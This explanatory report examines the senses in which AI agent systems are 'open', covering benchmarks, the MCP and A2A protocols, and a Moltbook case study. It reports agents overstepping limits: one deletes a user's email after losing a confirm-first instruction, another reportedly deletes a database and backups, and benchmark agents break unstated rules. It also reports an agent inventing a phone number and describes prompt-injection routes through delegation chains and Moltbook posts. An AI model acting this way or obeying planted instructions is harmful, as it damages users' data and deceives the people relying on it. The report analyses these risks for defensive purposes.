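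A second difficulty is deciding what the agent is authorized to do. As Foster points out, an agent that can spend money is not necessarily allowed to do so for every goal. For the bolt order, the manufacturer can decide once that the agent may request quotes and recommend one, but not pay. For the panels, questions come up that nobody anticipated, such as whether the agent may order samples or accept a confidentiality agreement to see a supplier's test data.

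Armesto and Kolb suggest that firms define a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the agent may take without asking. In their travel example, the agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare difference is at most 200. If the difference is near that limit, the agent asks first, and if it is above the limit, the agent must pass the decision to someone with authority. The more serious an action, the more certain the agent must be that it is allowed. They add that steps that are each permitted can be forbidden in combination. For example, a firm may let the same person draft one payment and approve another, but not draft and approve the same payment.

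An envelope is most useful for actions that the firm can foresee. For an open-ended task, the firm must either draw it broadly and accept some unexpected actions or draw it narrowly and have employees answer many questions. Agents can also lose a limit partway through a task. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to confirm before acting. When the agent's memory filled up, the framework compressed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely.

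Success is also hard to score because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, open-ended tasks usually lack a simple pass/fail criterion, and judging the result takes expertise and a lot of time. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were. The experiment cost about 1,000 dollars, of which only 25 dollars went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. A test that only checked whether the app was in the store would have missed this.

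### What agents do when instructions have gaps

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how agents behave when their instructions leave something out. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four agent frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it completed the task and kept to its constraints.

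| Instructions | Completed | Kept to constraints | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing goals are less dangerous than missing constraints, because the agent usually fails to finish and someone notices. When constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule, which an employer who checked only whether the work was done would miss.

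The zero is evidence that the agents don't work out unstated rules for themselves, at least in tasks like these. They did not disobey anyone, because Huang and colleagues had withheld the rules they scored the agents against. They had also deliberately put forbidden tools within the agents' reach. The purchasing agent might likewise use a rival's confidential price list if it found one and nobody had told it not to.

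Answering agents' questions would solve part of the problem. Questions received no reply in the experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on complete instructions. The estimated success rate with a missing goal rises from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, but with missing constraints it reaches only 3.2 per cent, because agents rarely ask about rules they don't know exist.

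Success on complete instructions was also a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates on complete instructions but the two lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) studies instructions for running software systems, where a mistake can destroy data. It mentions an agent that reportedly deleted a company's real database and its backups while working on the test system. The paper's benchmark has 69 kinds of task, each with 32 versions of the instruction that differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program checks what the agent changed.

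Across five combinations of model and framework, agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, by changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary. Counting only the runs in which the agent acted, the range is 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives this higher range as a share of all runs. How clearly the instruction identified the object mattered most. When the instruction named it exactly, 67.9 per cent of actions were correct and limited to what was necessary. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, the share was 8.6 per cent. Agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was high (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it was low (65.5 per cent).

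Ji and colleagues switched off human confirmation of each action, so the figures don't predict how often accidents happen in firms that keep it. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were also small versions. Haiku asked a question in roughly 40 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2 per cent, so the choice of model matters a lot.

Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (2026) presents a benchmark that removes information from long tasks and lets agents question a simulated user. It found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs.

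All three benchmarks are limited because the researchers know the intended task and hide part of it, so there is a correct answer to recover. With a truly open-ended request, the employee may not have decided what the joint has to withstand, and even a perfect question would only start a discussion among the firm's engineers.

### Open tasks without outsiders, and outsiders without open tasks

An open-ended task doesn't require open membership. Ji and colleagues ran each agent in its own container, a sealed software environment with restricted network access, so no other principal's agent could join. The agent still had to guess which object "the old one" meant. The manufacturer could create the same situation by putting one agent on a disconnected computer with the panel drawings and a price list and asking for a cheaper design. Proof of identity and deposits would be useless there because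 no other principal's agent would be present.

The manufacturer can also give its agent a fully specified task that involves unknown suppliers. For example, it could publish an address where any supplier's agent can submit a price, a quantity and a delivery date in numbered fields. The purchasing agent discards quotes that are incomplete or miss the required quantity or deadline, sorts the rest by price, breaks ties by the earlier date, and passes the top quote to an employee. It has no other tools. Membership is fully open, but the manufacturer has set the steps and the conditions of success before the first quote arrives. An unknown supplier can still win with a price it never intends to honour, and clearer instructions to the purchasing agent would not prevent that.

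## Open standards for connecting agents

A manufacturer that accepts quotes from any supplier's agent needs an open standard for messages, a published specification that anyone may implement, so that suppliers it has never heard of can send quotes without first asking for the format. If it dealt with only three known suppliers, a private format would do, because it could send each of them instructions.

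### Criteria for an open standard

Most definitions of an open standard draw on four criteria: a published text, permission to implement it, a process that outsiders can join, and more than one independent implementation. Standards bodies and governments disagree about how strict each criterion should be.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards for email and much of the internet, lets anyone read its specifications for free, while the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells most of its standards. Manufacturers can easily pay, but the price may put off a volunteer who wants to check one detail.

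Publishing a standard doesn't give people permission to implement it. If a company holds a patent on one step of a protocol, it can demand payment from everyone whose software performs that step. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, accepts this as long as the company offers licences to everyone on reasonable terms. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the standards for web pages, wants licences without fees. The British government has required royalty-free licences for open standards in its own software since 2012. The European Union's guidelines for public services also required them in 2004, but the 2010 version allowed reasonable fees, and the 2017 version allows fees but states a preference for royalty-free licences.

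Patent fees on a standard matter for agents because many agent frameworks are open source. A vendor can add a fee of two cents per copy to its price, but a framework that anyone may copy has no price, and nobody counts the copies. Defenders of fees reply that without them, companies with valuable patents would stay away from the standard. That argument is stronger for mobile phone networks, which depend on expensive radio research, than for a message format that one agent uses to ask another for a price.

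Circular A-119, the US government's guidance to its agencies on standards, focuses on process, including whether interested parties can take part, whether their interests are balanced, and whether someone who loses an argument can appeal. A company can publish a format and license it freely without offering any of this. Anthropic called its format for agent skills an "open standard" in December 2025 and, as Willison (2026) reports, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation on 29 October 2026. In the ten months between, competitors could use the format but had no neutral body to hear their objections.

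The IETF grants its highest status only to specifications with at least two independent implementations that work together, whereas ISO can publish a standard before any product exists. The IETF's rule guards against ambiguity. Suppose a specification requires a "delivery date", which one programmer takes to mean the day goods leave the factory and another the day they arrive. Two independent programs would expose the problem as soon as they exchanged quotes. If everyone used the same library, its developers would have settled the question without anyone noticing, and they would control the standard in practice.

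### A request for a quote, step by step

The bolt purchase uses both of the main protocols. MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A connects agents to one another. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025), MCP was originally designed for a much smaller job, connecting Claude's desktop app to local files and simple tools.

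The purchasing agent first checks how many bolts are in the warehouse. The stock database sits behind an MCP server, a program that gives the agent a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. If the server is on the internet and the firm has restricted access to it, the two follow the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

1. The agent's software asks for the stock figures. The server refuses and points to its authorization server, a service that issues access tokens.
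2. The software identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where its developer has published a description of it.
3. An employee approves particular permissions in a browser, for example to read the stock figures but not to change them.
4. The authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server, and the software attaches the token to every request.

The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the purchasing agent also uses a credit-check server run by a stranger, the stranger receives the token for credit checks but cannot use it to read the manufacturer's stock figures. If the agent later needs to reserve bolts, the warehouse server can specify the missing permission, and an employee can approve it then.

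Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that accepts requests from anyone still complies with the standard. The specification also does not define how the authorization server works, so the manufacturer decides how employees prove who they are and which actions each of them may approve.

The agent then contacts a supplier over A2A. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), explains that the agent usually fetches the supplier's Agent Card from a fixed path on the supplier's website. The card is public so that new customers can find it, but the address that receives requests should require credentials. A2A has no credentials of its own. A teaching page from VIPS explains that agents use the same tokens, keys and certificates as other online services, and that the card specifies which kind the supplier expects.

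Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a purchasing agent might send a supplier's agent a message asking for ten thousand bolts by 1 March. The supplier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state. If it needs more information, such as whether the bolts must be galvanised, it sets the state to "input required" and waits for an answer. The finished quote arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and the task is then complete. Nobody can reopen a completed task, so a counter-offer has to start a new one, although both can belong to the same conversation.

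The purchasing agent's call stays open until the task finishes or pauses, unless the agent asks for an immediate reply. This suits a quote that takes five seconds. If a salesperson has to approve the price tomorrow, the agent can check back at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier an address where it can send notifications.

| | Warehouse database, over MCP | Supplier's agent, over A2A |
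|---|---|---|
| What the other side declares | Its tools and their inputs; if access is restricted, where to get a token | Its skills, addresses and message formats; optionally, the credentials it expects |
| What the protocol can authenticate | The caller, by a token for this server only | The caller, by the credentials named in the card; the card itself, if the supplier has signed it |
| What the operators decide | Who may get a token, and which actions need an employee's approval | Which cards to trust, which callers to accept, and what a quote commits anyone to |

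specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists both signatures and security schemes as optional fields of the card. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key issued the card. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, warns that an Agent Card is not an authorization decision. Operators still have to check credentials and restrict which remote agents their own agents can reach. Lin's company sells software for this purpose, but Ghumare's guide supports the warning. Its sample server in JavaScript, meant as a first example for beginners, runs with authentication switched off.

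Neither protocol records whether a quote is a binding offer, what happens if the bolts arrive late, or who pays for a mistake. The parties can settle these matters by contract, but A2A makes it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, attribute this to A2A's opacity, which complicates verification and the assignment of liability. If a supplier's agent quotes a tenth of the right price, the manufacturer can see the task's history and the quote, but not what caused the error.

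### How open MCP and A2A are

Both specifications are free to read. Model Context Protocol's governance document puts the specification and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and A2A uses the same licence. Apache 2.0 includes a free licence to any patents that contributors hold on their own contributions, so both protocols would satisfy the British rule for contributors' patents. A company that never contributed could still claim a patent on a step in either protocol, and no licence from the project can prevent that.

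MCP and A2A now have the same host. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. MCP was one of its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), having both protocols in one foundation could give companies more freedom to choose AI providers by cost or performance.

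The foundation's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but Model Context Protocol (2025) stresses that each project keeps full control of its technical direction. Neutral ownership therefore doesn't determine who decides what goes into a protocol.

Anyone may propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the maintainers decide which proposals to sponsor. The project has no seats for companies, a rule intended to keep any one organisation from capturing it. Maintainers may still work for companies, however. Clare Liguori, who joined the Core Maintainers in April 2026, works for Amazon Web Services, and Nick Cooper works for OpenAI.

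Two Lead Maintainers rank above the six Core Maintainers, whom they appoint and remove, and can veto any decision. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, which then need the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and of the Linux Foundation's project company. The project calls this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life" and cites the programming language Python as a model. Python replaced its benevolent dictator with an elected council after he stepped down in 2018. Giving a few people final authority can keep a young protocol coherent, but it fits poorly with the American guidance, which recommends balanced interests and a right of appeal. As with OpenClaw, a critic can develop a separate copy, but it is of little use if everyone else stays with the original.

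The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that the direct competitors among A2A's 150 or more partner organisations would stay together only if none of them controlled the protocol. The foundation hosts the protocol, however, and companies have other reasons to join, such as monitoring a rival's project. Even so, shared governance is a change from 2025, when a single vendor wrote the protocol.

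The number of partners is also weak evidence of independent implementations. An organisation can support a standard without writing any software for it, and two companies that use the project's own library have tested only one reading of the standard. The partnership between Huawei and Tencent is better evidence because it requires two companies to make separate products work together. Tencent is connecting WeChat to Huawei's phone assistant over A2A so that users can send messages and start calls through the assistant. Many companies, including large cloud providers, have built their own MCP servers and clients.

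The A2A specification has only recently stopped changing fast. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and Ghumare thinks almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in the details. A request that omits the version number is treated as version 0.3, and an agent that accepts only 1.0 will reject it. A supplier that built its agent from an old guide could therefore fail to reach the manufacturer, even though both use A2A.

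### Public protocols and private networks

A standard defines the format of messages, while a network's operators decide who may send them. Email, bank payments and a private A2A deployment all use public standards, but their rules for admitting newcomers differ.

Anyone can set up an email server without asking permission, because the standards are free and no central body approves new servers. But the server's messages may not reach anyone, because each receiving provider sets its own rules for accepting mail. Gmail has required all senders to authenticate their mail since 2024, and other providers consult blocklists.

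Swift, the messaging network for banks, now uses ISO 20022 for cross-border payments. This format is also public, and ISO offers its message definitions as free downloads. Anyone can therefore write a correctly formatted payment message, but only institutions that meet Swift's conditions can send it over the network. In March 2022 Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on the European Union's orders, though those banks could still read and use the standard.

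The manufacturer could likewise run its A2A endpoint for three suppliers under contract, giving each of them credentials and refusing everyone else's requests. A fourth supplier could fetch the public card and format its message correctly, but the endpoint would still refuse it. The manufacturer could also keep the useful details out of the public card, since A2A has an extended card for callers who have proved their identity. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a function that returns it. If the manufacturer later opened the endpoint to everyone, it would change only the access rules, not the message format.

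| | Standard | Who admits newcomers | What a newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Public | Each receiving provider | A server, a domain and a good enough reputation |
| Swift | Public | Swift, under its rules and the law | Eligibility and Swift's approval |
| Private A2A deployment | Public | The manufacturer | A contract and credentials |

### Registries and directories

A purchasing agent has to find a supplier before it can ask for a quote. Ghumare lists three ways to obtain an Agent Card: from the fixed path on a website, from a registry, or from a preconfigured list. The fixed path works only if the agent already knows the supplier's web address. With a preconfigured list, the manufacturer decides which suppliers to consider, whereas whoever runs a registry makes part of that decision.

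For example, forty bolt makers in the region might run A2A agents. A commercial registry lists twelve that have paid a fee, and the purchasing agent requests quotes from only the first three results. The other thirty-seven follow the standard but never receive a request. They can still use the protocol, and if the manufacturer's endpoint is open, they can send it unsolicited quotes. If the manufacturer accepts quotes only from listed agents, however, the registry's operator decides who can trade with it.

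The registry's operator also influences the order in which agents appear. An agent that routes work to others reads the skills listed on each card, so Ghumare compares the examples on a card to advertising copy. A supplier with a well-written card may get requests that a better supplier misses. Xiong and colleagues list validating Agent Cards at scale as an unsolved problem in A2A. A registry that checks its entries would therefore be useful, but its checks would also determine which agents can be listed.

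The MCP project opened a public registry of servers as a preview in September 2025. The registry checks that publishers control the names they use and leaves it to others to build selective catalogues from its data. A company can make a similar selection through its sign-in system. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, with which an organisation chooses MCP servers centrally and employees get access to them when they first sign in. Employees don't get access through this system to a server the organisation hasn't chosen, even if that server fully complies with the protocol.

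Several groups are working on broader directories. The Agentic AI Foundation names AI Catalog, AGNTCY and the domain name system among the candidates. Anyone can buy a domain, so a directory based on domain names would be the easiest to join, including for impostors. PANDA, the web of trust in which existing members vouch for newcomers, has no central list, but it leaves out suppliers nobody has vouched for.

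### Does a common interface make agents safer?

A common interface can make security easier because firms have fewer connections to check. If five agents each need twenty tools and every pair needs its own connector, the firm has a hundred connectors, each with its own passwords and logging method. With a common protocol, it needs five clients and twenty servers. It can also send all the traffic through a gateway, a program that applies the same rules to every request. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts a gateway called agentgateway, which manages routing, access rules and monitoring.

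The manufacturer could check the identity of every caller at the gateway and record which agent requested what. If an employee left or an agent misbehaved, the firm could withdraw that person's or agent's access in one place. The July 2026 version of MCP also documents the use of OpenTelemetry, a common method for following a request from one program to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). With a hundred separate connectors, an investigator would have to piece together a request's path from many different logs.

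These controls apply only inside the firm, because the manufacturer cannot read a supplier's logs or recall what it has already sent. Xiong and colleagues conclude that A2A needs richer records than it currently guarantees.

The same interface makes it easier for strangers to reach the agent. When each connection required custom programming, a fraudulent supplier had to persuade someone at the manufacturer to build one. That requirement was an unintended barrier, and an open A2A endpoint removes it. A fraudster can write one agent, look for Agent Cards at the standard path on thousands of websites, and send every open endpoint a tempting quote. Each attempt costs almost nothing, so the fraud can be profitable even if nearly all of them fail.

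Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that when agents delegate work in chains, an attacker who changes the instructions at one step can affect every later step. For example, the manufacturer's agent might ask a wholesaler's agent for a quote, and the wholesaler's agent might ask three factories. A hidden instruction from one factory could then reach the manufacturer's agent in the wholesaler's answer, even though the manufacturer has never dealt with that factory and may not know it exists.

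Deng and colleagues recommend that operators trace who delegated what and be able to quarantine suspicious agents. They also recommend message formats that separate instructions from content. A2A partly supports this because a message can contain structured data as well as text, but a manufacturer that wants quotes only in fixed fields has to enforce that rule itself.

Neither paper measures whether attacks become more or less frequent after firms adopt a common protocol, since Deng and colleagues review other research and Xiong and colleagues survey designs. The effect probably depends on who may connect. A firm that admits only contracted suppliers gets most of the security benefit with little added exposure, while one that opens its endpoint to everyone has to apply the same controls to many more connections.

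### NIST's work on agent standards

The US government wants agents to connect more easily and be more secure. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI said that people will not trust unreliable agents, and that agents that cannot work together could fragment the market and slow adoption.

ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts of the initiative: support for industry-led standards, including American leadership in international standards bodies; support for open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain; and research on agent security and identity. NIST does not intend to write a rival to MCP or A2A, and the first two parts leave the protocols to industry and the developers who maintain them. The third addresses a problem that existing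 protocols largely leave to operators: how to know whose agent is calling and what it is allowed to do.

NIST began by asking for comments on the security of agents, due 9 March, and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization, due 2 April, according to Captain Compliance. It also planned to meet with particular industries from April about what keeps them from adopting agents, and promised guidelines and reference designs later. NIST is not a regulator, so following its guidelines is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

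For the bolt purchase, the work on identity matters most. If NIST's guidance led to a common way of showing which company an agent works for, the manufacturer could verify a new supplier's agent in minutes instead of exchanging credentials by hand. The manufacturer would still have to decide whether to buy from that supplier.

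## Which kinds of openness occur together and which do not

A system can have open membership without an open-ended task. The manufacturer's numbered-field tender, for example, admits any supplier's agent but leaves the purchasing agent nothing to work out. Comparing existing systems shows how far the other kinds of openness also occur separately.

### Six systems compared

A question mark in the table means the answer rests on an inference or a disputed reading. The "task" column describes typical use, because a user can give any agent an exact order. The "standard" column counts only standards for connecting agents to tools or to one another, such as MCP and A2A, because every online program uses some public standard.

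| System | Membership | Weights | Framework source | Extensions | Task | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent on Claude Opus | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Claude Code on a Claude model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aider on an open-weight model | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No? |
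| WeChat linked to Huawei's phone assistant | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No? | Yes |
| Moltbook | Yes | Mixed | Mixed? | Mixed? | Yes | No? |

OpenClaw's code has an MIT licence, and anyone can publish skills for it. It works with any model, but its developers recommended the closed Opus 4.6, partly because it resists hidden instructions better. They describe OpenClaw as a personal, single-user assistant, and by default it ignores unknown senders until the user approves them, so membership is closed. Its tasks can be fairly open-ended. Willison (2026) reports in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that one user had it buy a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. Its use of an open standard is doubtful, because the evidence that it supports MCP comes from *Introduction to OpenClaw* on ClawDocs, which may not be an official site.

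Claude Code is one of the products that Staufer and colleagues class as fully closed, yet it accepts third-party skills and MCP servers. It can start sub-agents, but strangers' agents cannot join them. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, it changed only the model, and with it the answer in the "weights" column. (GLM-5.3 is open-weight in the usual sense, though only Weights Available AI in the G7's.)

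Aider is open source and lets users choose their model, including one that runs on their own machine. *Clawed and Dangerous* lists it as having no third-party extensibility, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that it doesn't use MCP either.

The link between WeChat and Huawei's assistant uses A2A and involves two partners. Users ask the assistant to send a message or start a call, so the agents have little to work out. A2A hides each side's model and code from the other, and outsiders don't know them either, so three cells are unknown.

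Moltbook is a social network for AI agents with different owners, each of whom chooses their agent's model and framework. Some members evidently used closed models, since *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes OpenAI access keys in the agents' private messages. Many members ran OpenClaw, but anyone could join with a private script instead. Some probably did, though nobody has counted them.

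### Does any sense entail another?

One sense of "open" entails another if every system open in the first sense is also open in the second. The six senses give 6 × 5 = 30 possible entailments, and one counterexample refutes any one of them. Each cell in the next table names a counterexample, a system that is open in the row's sense but not in the column's. A group counts as open in a given sense only if every member is.

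| Open in | but not membership | but not weights | but not source | but not extensions | but not task | but not standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | – | Moltbook | Moltbook? | Moltbook? | Constructed | Moltbook? |
| Weights | GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | – | GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | Aider | Constructed | Aider? |
| Source | OpenClaw | OpenClaw | – | Aider | Constructed | Aider? |
| Extensions | Claude Code | Claude Code | Claude Code | – | Constructed | Constructed |
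| Task | Claude Code | Claude Code | Claude Code | Aider | – | Aider? |
| Standard | Claude Code | Claude Code | Claude Code | Constructed | WeChat link? | – |

Real systems are counterexamples to 17 of the 30 claims. Another seven have a real system as a counterexample, but one of its table cells is doubtful. The remaining six have only constructed counterexamples.

The constructed cases are ordinary, and real examples of all of them probably exist. An OpenClaw agent that runs on GLM-5.3-Flash and copies the steel price from one website every morning has open weights, open source and extensions, but not an open-ended task. The numbered-field tender has open membership without an open-ended task. A software company that gives outside developers a private plug-in format under contract would have extensions without a standard. The manufacturer would have a standard without extensions if it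 exchanged quotes over A2A but let only its own programmers change the purchasing agent's tools.

Extensions and standards are the only pair for which none of the six systems has one without the other, so an example of either one alone has to be constructed. This is probably because MCP has become a common way for outsiders to supply tools, so a vendor that wants extensions often adopts the standard too. The six systems were hand-picked and two of them use Claude Code, so they can't show how strong the association is in general.

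Two of the results depend on the definitions. An outsider can always copy Aider's code and add a new tool to the copy. If that counted as extending the agent, every open-source framework would be extensible by definition. It doesn't count here because the change doesn't affect the original agent or its users.

Moltbook had open membership, but its interface was not an open standard, because its owner could change it alone and there was only one implementation. Moltbook did publish instructions for the interface, but a stranger's agent has to learn somewhere how to address the system it wants to join. If any published interface were an open standard, open membership would nearly always bring one with it. The instructions came as a skill, a format that Anthropic had already called an open standard. The skill told agents how to use the site, but the messages themselves still went through an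 interface that Moltbook's owner controlled.

### What the bare word rules out

Under the definitions used here, each of the six senses depends on a separate decision: whether to publish the weights, how to license the code, whether to accept outside tools, how to word the request, which protocol to use and who may join. A system's builders and users can make these decisions in any combination, so all 2⁶ = 64 profiles are possible. Refuting the 30 claims does not prove this by itself, because two senses together could entail a third even if neither does so alone.

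If "it is open" means that the system is open in at least one sense, it rules out only one of the 64 possible profiles, the one in which every answer is no, while "its framework is open source" rules out 32.

A buyer who wants to audit an agent's code and considers all 64 profiles equally likely would put the chance that the framework is open source at 32 in 64, or 50 per cent. After the vendor says "it is open", the chance rises only to 32 in 63, or 50.8 per cent. Real systems are not spread evenly over the profiles, so the true figures will differ. The buyer would learn much more from the word if they already knew that this vendor habitually uses "open" only for source code.

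### Moltbook

Moltbook is the clearest case of open membership in the comparison, and claims about its membership were the least reliable. The site, a forum resembling Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Its home page described it as a place for AI agents where humans were "welcome to observe".

Owners signed up their agents by sending them a link to the site's skill file. The agent followed the instructions to register itself, then returned a link that let the owner claim the account by posting on X. The skill also included instructions to fetch another file from the site about every four hours and follow it. Willison pointed out that anyone who took over the site could therefore give instructions to every agent that used the skill.

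Agents on Moltbook seemed to debate their own consciousness and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk saw the site as the early stages of the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control. A widely shared post, in which an agent wanted private spaces away from human observers, contributed to the excitement. MIT Technology Review later found that a human had written the post, according to Sharma in *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*.

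On 31 January Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits who can read which rows, but Moltbook's had no such rules. Anyone could read the access tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. With a token, an attacker could post as that agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, so they could have planted instructions in text that thousands of agents were reading. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz made contact.

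The database also listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. A person could publish a post under an agent's name with a single web request. The number of registered agents was therefore no guide to the number of participants, though this doesn't prove that people wrote most of the posts.

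Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from those that people prompted. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times between an account's posts divided by their average. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Of six viral episodes, four began with irregular accounts and none with a clearly autonomous one.

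The study is a preprint, and its percentages are uncertain because its scoring method can misclassify autonomous agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random fraction *p* of those occasions scores about √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three times out of four. The true share of autonomous agents could therefore be higher than 15.3 per cent. A single long gap can also change the classification. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 48-hour break, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced.

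Such a break occurred when the site went offline for about 44 hours after the breach, and it provided a test of Li's method. Moltbook had reset every access token, so no agent could return until its owner logged it in again. If irregular accounts had attentive owners, those accounts should have come back first. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports the method, but it shows only that these owners were paying attention, not that they wrote the posts.

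Some researchers have taken Moltbook's description of itself at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the interaction loop. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) also treat the site as populated only by agents, and find that activity and popularity follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. The similarity is less surprising if people prompted many of the posts. De Marzo and colleagues count about 185,000 active agents, a small fraction of the millions that Moltbook advertised.

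Openness also let in hostile posts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and marked 18.28 per cent as harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", the category in which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted skills, made up 1.48 per cent, or 3,378 posts. This figure is more reliable because a security specialist checked the malicious category by hand. The study counted posts that agents could read but did not measure how many agents obeyed them.

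Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, as Fortune (2026) reported. A few days later the site's new terms made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

The site is still running. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, found 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which 214,000 were verified and linked to a human. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts in its sample from June to September, up from 6 per cent during the viral phase. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post every half hour. Posts about consciousness had become rare, and posts about engineering and security more common.

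Posting may now require solving a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to be easy for a machine and hard for a person. A person can have a language model solve it, so a correct solution proves that a model took part but not that an agent chose what to write.

Moltbook's membership was more open than its owner claimed, because people could take part as well as agents. Its database was also open, in a way that none of the six columns records. Strangers could read the private messages, although nobody had decided to let them. Paris and colleagues call this involuntary kind of openness non-isolation, and it could have happened just as easily to a site that admitted only approved agents.

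### How one kind of openness can lead to another

Even if no sense entails another, one can make another more likely or change its effects.

Published weights let people run agents without an account at a model's developer, as OpenClaw's users can do with a local model. This should make it easier for strangers' agents to enter systems with open membership. It matters most for someone the developers have banned, such as a fraudster who wants to send the manufacturer false quotes. There is strong evidence that this is possible, but little evidence of how many agents it adds. Moltbook filled up quickly even though OpenClaw's developers recommended a closed model. People who rent an open-weight model still need an account with a hosting company.

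A public protocol should make it easier for outsiders to join a system, because a supplier that has built one A2A agent can approach every buyer that uses A2A. The reasoning is sound, but no study compares how many outsiders join similar systems with and without a common protocol. ClawDocs counts more than 32,600 MCP servers, which is consistent with this reasoning but could also reflect the general rush to build agents.

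Moltbook is evidence that the effect may be smaller than it seems. According to Li, more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, through an interface that no other site used. Even allowing for owners who registered dozens of agents each, joining was clearly easy. Connecting to a private interface used to require a programmer, but an OpenClaw agent could read the instructions and connect itself. If agents get better at this, a common protocol will matter less for joining and more for things that a page of instructions can't provide, such as a way to check who is calling.

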